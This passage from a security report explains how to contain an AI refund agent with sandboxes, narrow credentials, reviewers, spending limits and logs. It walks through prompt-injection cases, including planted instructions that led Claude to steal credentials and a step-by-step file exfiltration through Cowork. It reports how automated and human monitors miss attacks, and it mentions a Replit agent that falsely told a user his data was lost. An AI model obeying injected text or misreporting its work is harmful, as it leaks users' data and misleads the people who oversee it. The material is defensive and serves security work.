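Experts disagree about whether a model may write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic says that no part of it should come from model output, even in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule. *ToolFence* uses a model to write the policy but shows it only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions. Progent, a system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, lets a model draft and update rules but requires approval before they grant any new power. The shop needs one short policy, so writing it by hand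 is easy and safer. A general assistant that gets a different task every few minutes couldn't rely on handwritten policies.

### Read-only copies

A read replica is a copy of a live database that updates when the original does but can't be edited directly. If the agent looks up customers there, it can't delete or alter their records. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production.

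A replica contains the same customer data as the original, so the shop still has to restrict which rows the agent can read. It also runs slightly behind the live database and may not show a recent refund yet, so the check for duplicate refunds should use the live records. Because a replica copies deletions too, it can't serve as a backup.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, limits which files, programs and network connections the code inside it can reach. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent write only in its working folder and blocks the network by default. With those limits in place, Claude Code could show users 84% fewer permission prompts.

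In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking prompt that included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the limits on files and network connections could have stopped the theft.

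A sandbox can't protect against commands that run before it starts. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so an untrusted project could run commands during startup. Isolation also limits what defenders can monitor. Companies testing Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine.

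The ticket agent can't run commands, so it gains less from a sandbox than a coding agent does. The shop should still sandbox it, in case a malicious ticket exploits a bug in the software that reads tickets.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A firewall can limit an agent to a short list of network addresses, but stolen data can leave through an address on the list. In January 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported, PromptArmor found such a route through Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork has to contact in order to work:

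1. The attacker gets a file into the user's folder. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads the user's other files.
3. Claude uploads them to Anthropic using the attacker's key.
4. The firewall lets the upload through because the destination is on the list, and the attacker downloads the files from his account.

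The firewall allowed this leak because it checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it, much as the audited frameworks check the tool but not its arguments. Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats permitting an address as permitting the use of everything available there.

The shop's agent needs to reach only the broker and the model's provider. Even with access limited to those two, a hijacked agent could leak somebody else's address if the broker's refund call includes a free-text note that customers can read. The shop should remove the note or choose its wording from a fixed list.

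### Caches, files and memory that jobs share

The Cline attack probably passed from the triage job to the release job through a shared cache, so isolation has to cover any resources that jobs share.

In June, six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub announced a new default for caches in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Jobs that outsiders can start may still read the main branch's shared cache but can't write to it. The new default seems to cover the triage job in Cline's repository, which any new issue could start. Cline had already gone further and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

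Build artefacts, the files one job produces for another, can carry an attacker's code in the same way. GitHub declares in its Agentic Workflows which files each stage may produce and which later stages may use them. This limits where a bad file can travel, but a stage that is allowed to use the file still has to treat its contents as untrusted.

Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working folder loads again each time the agent starts, so an attacker who succeeds once may not need to try again. Memory can also carry private information from one task into a later one, a threat that *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists. The shop can avoid both problems by starting each ticket with an empty memory.

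The shop's accounting program is a neighbouring job because it reads records that the agent writes. The agent should therefore save only a status, such as "refunded" or "needs staff", so that the records can't carry instructions to the accounting program.

### The ticket agent's blast radius, before and after

With these controls in place, a model that an attacker has completely fooled can do much less.

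| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paying money | Can refund any payment the shop has ever taken | Can refund up to $200 for the ticket author's own order, and $3,000 a night across all tickets |
| Reading data | Every customer table | One customer's record and orders |
| Changing data | Can alter or wipe every table | Can set one ticket's status from a fixed list |
| Stealing keys | Both keys work until somebody changes them | The agent holds only a ten-minute token for one ticket, and the token works only through the broker |
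| Affecting other programs | Can leave text for the accounting program | Can leave only a status |

In the earlier example, five successful attacks a year cost the shop $1,000,000. At $200 each they would cost $1,000.

The remaining losses come from actions the agent is permitted to take. False claims about broken kettles still succeed. An attacker with many accounts and many small orders could take up to $3,000 a night, or about $90,000 in a month if nobody noticed. The attacker could also use up the nightly limit early, which would leave honest customers waiting until staff arrive. A lower limit would reduce the theft but make it easier to cause this delay.

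The table also holds only if the broker and the policy check work. They now have the power the agent used to have, so a bug in either could restore most of the old blast radius. Anthropic says established isolation software held up well in its products and the parts it built itself were the ones that failed. A small shop has even more reason to use existing software for the broker and write only the refund rules itself.

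### The cost of keeping permissions narrow

Narrow permissions need maintenance, as CaMeL's policies do. *ToolFence* depends on a reviewed list of every tool's arguments and effects, which somebody must update whenever a tool changes. GitHub's read-only cache slowed some legitimate workflows until their owners added a separate job to fill it.

If a narrow control doesn't fit the work, people tend to keep the broad one. npm's trusted publishing, a safer system meant to replace long-lived tokens, accepted only one workflow per package until September 2026. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers who published stable and preview versions from separate workflows had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token. Some projects still had these tokens more than a year after trusted publishing became available.

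The work also grows with the number of tools, and a coding agent may need dozens, with different ones each time. *ActGov* (2026) adds that the same argument can be harmless when the user supplies it and malicious when it comes from an untrusted email, so a rule for each tool may not be enough.

A company can sometimes avoid the work by giving the agent fewer tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks because those solutions may carry less risk. The shop has already moved most of its refund process into ordinary code. If it replaced the free-text ticket with a form with fields for an order number and a reason chosen from a list, many refunds wouldn't need a language model.

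## What can stand in for the human who is not watching?

Narrow credentials still leave the shop exposed to bad refunds that its rules permit. A person who checked each refund might catch some of them, and Meta's Rule of Two would then allow an agent with all three risky properties. But the agent works at two in the morning, when no one is checking refunds, so the shop needs other ways to do at least part of the reviewer's job.

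### How well do people review?

An approval gate pauses an agent before an action and lets it proceed only if a person agrees. The gate protects the company if the person is paying attention and can see enough to judge the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were harmless, so Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

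Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that it compared with these testers, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. An employee guarding her own company's money would probably do better, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much. If she did no better than the testers, she would reduce the shop's expected annual loss with the broad payments key only from $1,000,000 to $864,000. The reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped 90% of bad actions, reduced it to $100,000.

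Even an alert reviewer can make the wrong decision if she sees only the agent's description of its proposed action. Suppose she reads "Refund for damaged kettle, order verified". The model wrote that line after reading the customer's ticket, so a ticket that misled the model has also shaped what she reads. An agent's description can also be wrong without any attacker, as when the Replit agent falsely claimed that Lemkin couldn't recover his data.

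### Asking about fewer actions

The shop can require staff approval only for refunds that are large or hard to reverse. In its joint guidance with other national agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify a fraudulent refund as routine.

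Some evidence indicates that people take more care over larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Suppose the 40 tickets on a typical night lead to 30 valid refund requests, and only three exceed the $200 limit on automatic refunds. The broker, which holds the payments key, could handle each kind of request as follows.

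| Request | At night | In the morning |
|---|---|---|
| $45 for a kettle, within every rule | The broker pays it | The payment appears in a list |
| $610 for a coffee machine, within every rule except the $200 limit | The broker holds it | An employee approves or refuses it |
| $190 to a card the customer never used | The broker refuses it | An employee sees the refusal and reads the ticket |
| $80, when the night's payments already total $2,950 | The broker holds it, because it would exceed the $3,000 limit | An employee checks why the night was so expensive, then decides |

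The employee now makes three or four decisions instead of thirty. Her screen should show the order, the amount paid, the courier's delivery record and any earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's records. It should also show the ticket, labelled as the customer's claim. The $200 limit should apply to the total refunded on each order, so that several small refunds can't add up to a large one without review.

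A held refund stays unpaid until somebody approves it, while a delayed refund goes out after a set time unless somebody objects. The shop could delay its small refunds until ten in the morning, which would give staff an hour to cancel any that looked wrong. Honest customers would wait only a few hours longer. But if the staff are busy or on holiday, every delayed refund goes out anyway, so a delay is a poor choice for the $610 coffee machine.

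### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, built on a language model, that checks actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the experiment, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

Auto mode's classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had taken a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

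An automated reviewer that reads the same hostile text as the agent it checks is vulnerable to the same manipulation. A ticket that leads the agent to make a payment may well lead a second model to approve it, especially if both are copies of the same model. The agent's explanation can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic therefore shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's prose or the tool results. An instruction planted in a web page never reaches this classifier, although it can still mislead the agent.

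Removing that text also removes evidence. When an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. A refund reviewer without the ticket can check the order but not whether the kettle arrived broken. The shop could give its reviewer the courier's record and the customer's past refunds, which the customer can't easily rewrite. Auto mode wouldn't fit the shop well, because it judges consent from a user's messages and the nightly agent has no user.

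The expected loss rises if the agent and the reviewer share a weakness. If five attacks a year fool the agent and the reviewer independently misses 11% of them, the expected annual loss with the broad key is $110,000. If the reviewer reads the same tickets and misses half of those attacks, the loss is $500,000. The 11% figure may be too low, because Anthropic measured it on plainly dangerous commands, and a fraudulent refund looks like any other refund.

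Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 indirect prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how much auto mode's reviewer helps. Results for OpenAI's coding agent are a better measure of a reviewer's effect. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automated reviewer on, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

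### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required that one person propose a payment and another approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied this principle to an agent that can run commands on a computer. The system has four roles:

- **The planner** drafts an action.
- **The policy gate** checks the action against fixed rules and either allows it, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the request counts as denied.
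- **The executor** runs an approved action after checking the approval again.
- **The auditor** periodically reviews the record of decisions and reports anything unresolved.

Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests on earlier versions showed that an agent could change a file after approval or reuse an old approval.

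The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised operations could not have run on the test computer, so Jing left them out of the attack success rates below.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
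| A simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large improvement and for all the refused normal tasks. Some of those tasks failed because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder where the sandbox blocked writes.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. The rates are close, but the simulation had predicted that five different attacks would have an effect. The full system also wrongly allowed 23% of dangerous operations on a separate measure, which appears to cover the 74 openly dangerous ones. So the rules need more work even on undisguised attacks.

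Jing also tested whether a model could act as the gate if its prompt told it to require approval before anything dangerous. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. The five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even with the setting that should minimise randomness. The fixed gate, by contrast, gives the same answer whenever the action and the policy are the same.

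Jing's main figures overstate the models' failure rates because they assume that an agent grants its own requests for approval. A model that followed instructions and asked a person still counts as having permitted the action. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted every disguised attack, though it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. If an unattended agent's unanswered requests count as denied, both the models and the four-role system should let fewer attacks through, but they may also finish less work.

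The shop already has most of these roles. The agent proposes a refund, the policy check approves or rejects it, and the broker pays it. The shop still needs an auditor, which should be a person or at least a program the agent can't influence. Jing cites an industry warning that separation fails when agents can approve one another's requests.

### Limits, halts and recovery

A spending limit works without anyone reviewing individual refunds. The shop's $3,000 nightly limit sets the maximum loss, and an hourly limit can give staff time to react. If the broker pays no more than $500 an hour, an attacker who starts at two o'clock can't reach the nightly limit until about eight. An alarm at three could wake an employee while $2,500 of the limit is still unspent. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no time to react, so destructive actions need a block or a hold rather than a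 rate limit.

A person or a program must be able to stop the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for kill switches and for prompt removal of agents that are no longer in use, because those agents may still have working access. The shop should put its switch in the broker, which can refuse every request and stop issuing tokens whatever the agent is doing. The switch also needs an automatic trigger for overnight runs. Claude Code ends an unattended run in auto mode after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The shop might skip a ticket after three refusals and stop the whole run only when several tickets have failed, so that one unusual ticket doesn't delay the other refunds.

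Mechanisms that stop an agent need testing with parts of the system broken. In Jing's fault tests, the system correctly refused to act in 87.5% of cases, but it didn't refuse in about four of the 32 faults.

Backups help with damaged data but can't bring back money. Restoring the shop's database can even cause a second loss, because a backup from midnight has no record of the refunds the agent paid at two, and the agent could pay them again the next night. Staff should compare the restored database with the payments company's records before restarting the agent. They should also practise the procedure on a spare machine and time it. PocketOS learned the age of its latest usable backup only after it had lost the live data.

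### Logs that somebody reads

A log can't prevent a bad refund, but someone who reads it can stop the same attack from working for a month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to review any request to delete log records before it goes through. They also warn that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the log entries look legitimate. In the shop's log, a stolen refund would appear as a normal payment by the refund agent.

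Logs can also lose entries. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any error, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Making the programs take turns fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The shop's broker should write the log, and a program should compare the log's total with the payments company's statement every morning, so that a missing entry would show up as a difference.

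Somebody still has to look at individual refunds. If one of the 27 small ones is fraudulent every night, and an employee checks five of them at random each morning, she has about a 56% chance of checking a fraudulent one within four days. She may not recognise it, but the check takes only a few minutes a day, and the attacker can't know which refunds she will pick.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

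A company with agents from several vendors would have to rebuild these checks for each one. The Agent Control Standard is meant to give the checks a common connection point. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had taken on the standard, which began outside the organisation. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes hooks, points where an agent's software pauses so that an outside program can apply a policy. That program, called a Guardian Agent in the standard, can permit, deny, modify or defer an action before it happens, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Pillar is a founding contributor to the standard and sells this kind of protection. The standard also covers a common log format and an inventory of each agent's models and tools.

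Much of this was still a plan. Version 0.1 consists of documentation, requirements and data formats. According to a July 2026 copy of the project's description, *Agent Control Standard*, version 1 would add a sample guardian and the code that connects an agent to the standard. Version 2 would add software that produces the inventory. Only version 3 would extend two common protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, to support denying and modifying actions.

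A common hook would save engineering work, but it wouldn't improve the guardian's decisions. A guardian that uses a language model to read the ticket still has the weakness described above. The shop has only one agent and already checks refunds at its broker, so it has little reason to wait. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with a confusingly similar name.

### What official and industry bodies advised in 2026

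In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for methods of measuring and improving agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that most respondents thought existing security principles still applied but needed adapting. Amazon, Microsoft and many others wanted NIST to add material on agents to its current frameworks rather than create a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

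In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. But it warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. It also recommends limiting an agent's tools and actions in ways that nothing in its prompt can override.

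National cyber agencies were stricter. In their joint guidance from May, they advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets has its permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses those permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact actions and advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy.

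Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it made auto mode the default for many of its product's users.

The shop's original agent, with access to every customer's data and every past payment, clearly fell outside the agencies' advice. The redesigned one is harder to classify because it pays at most $200 for an order without review, but it still handles personal data, and a payment is hard to reverse. The shop could follow the strictest reading and hold every refund until morning. An employee would then have about thirty refunds to approve each day, nearly all of them harmless, and could easily get used to approving them without looking.
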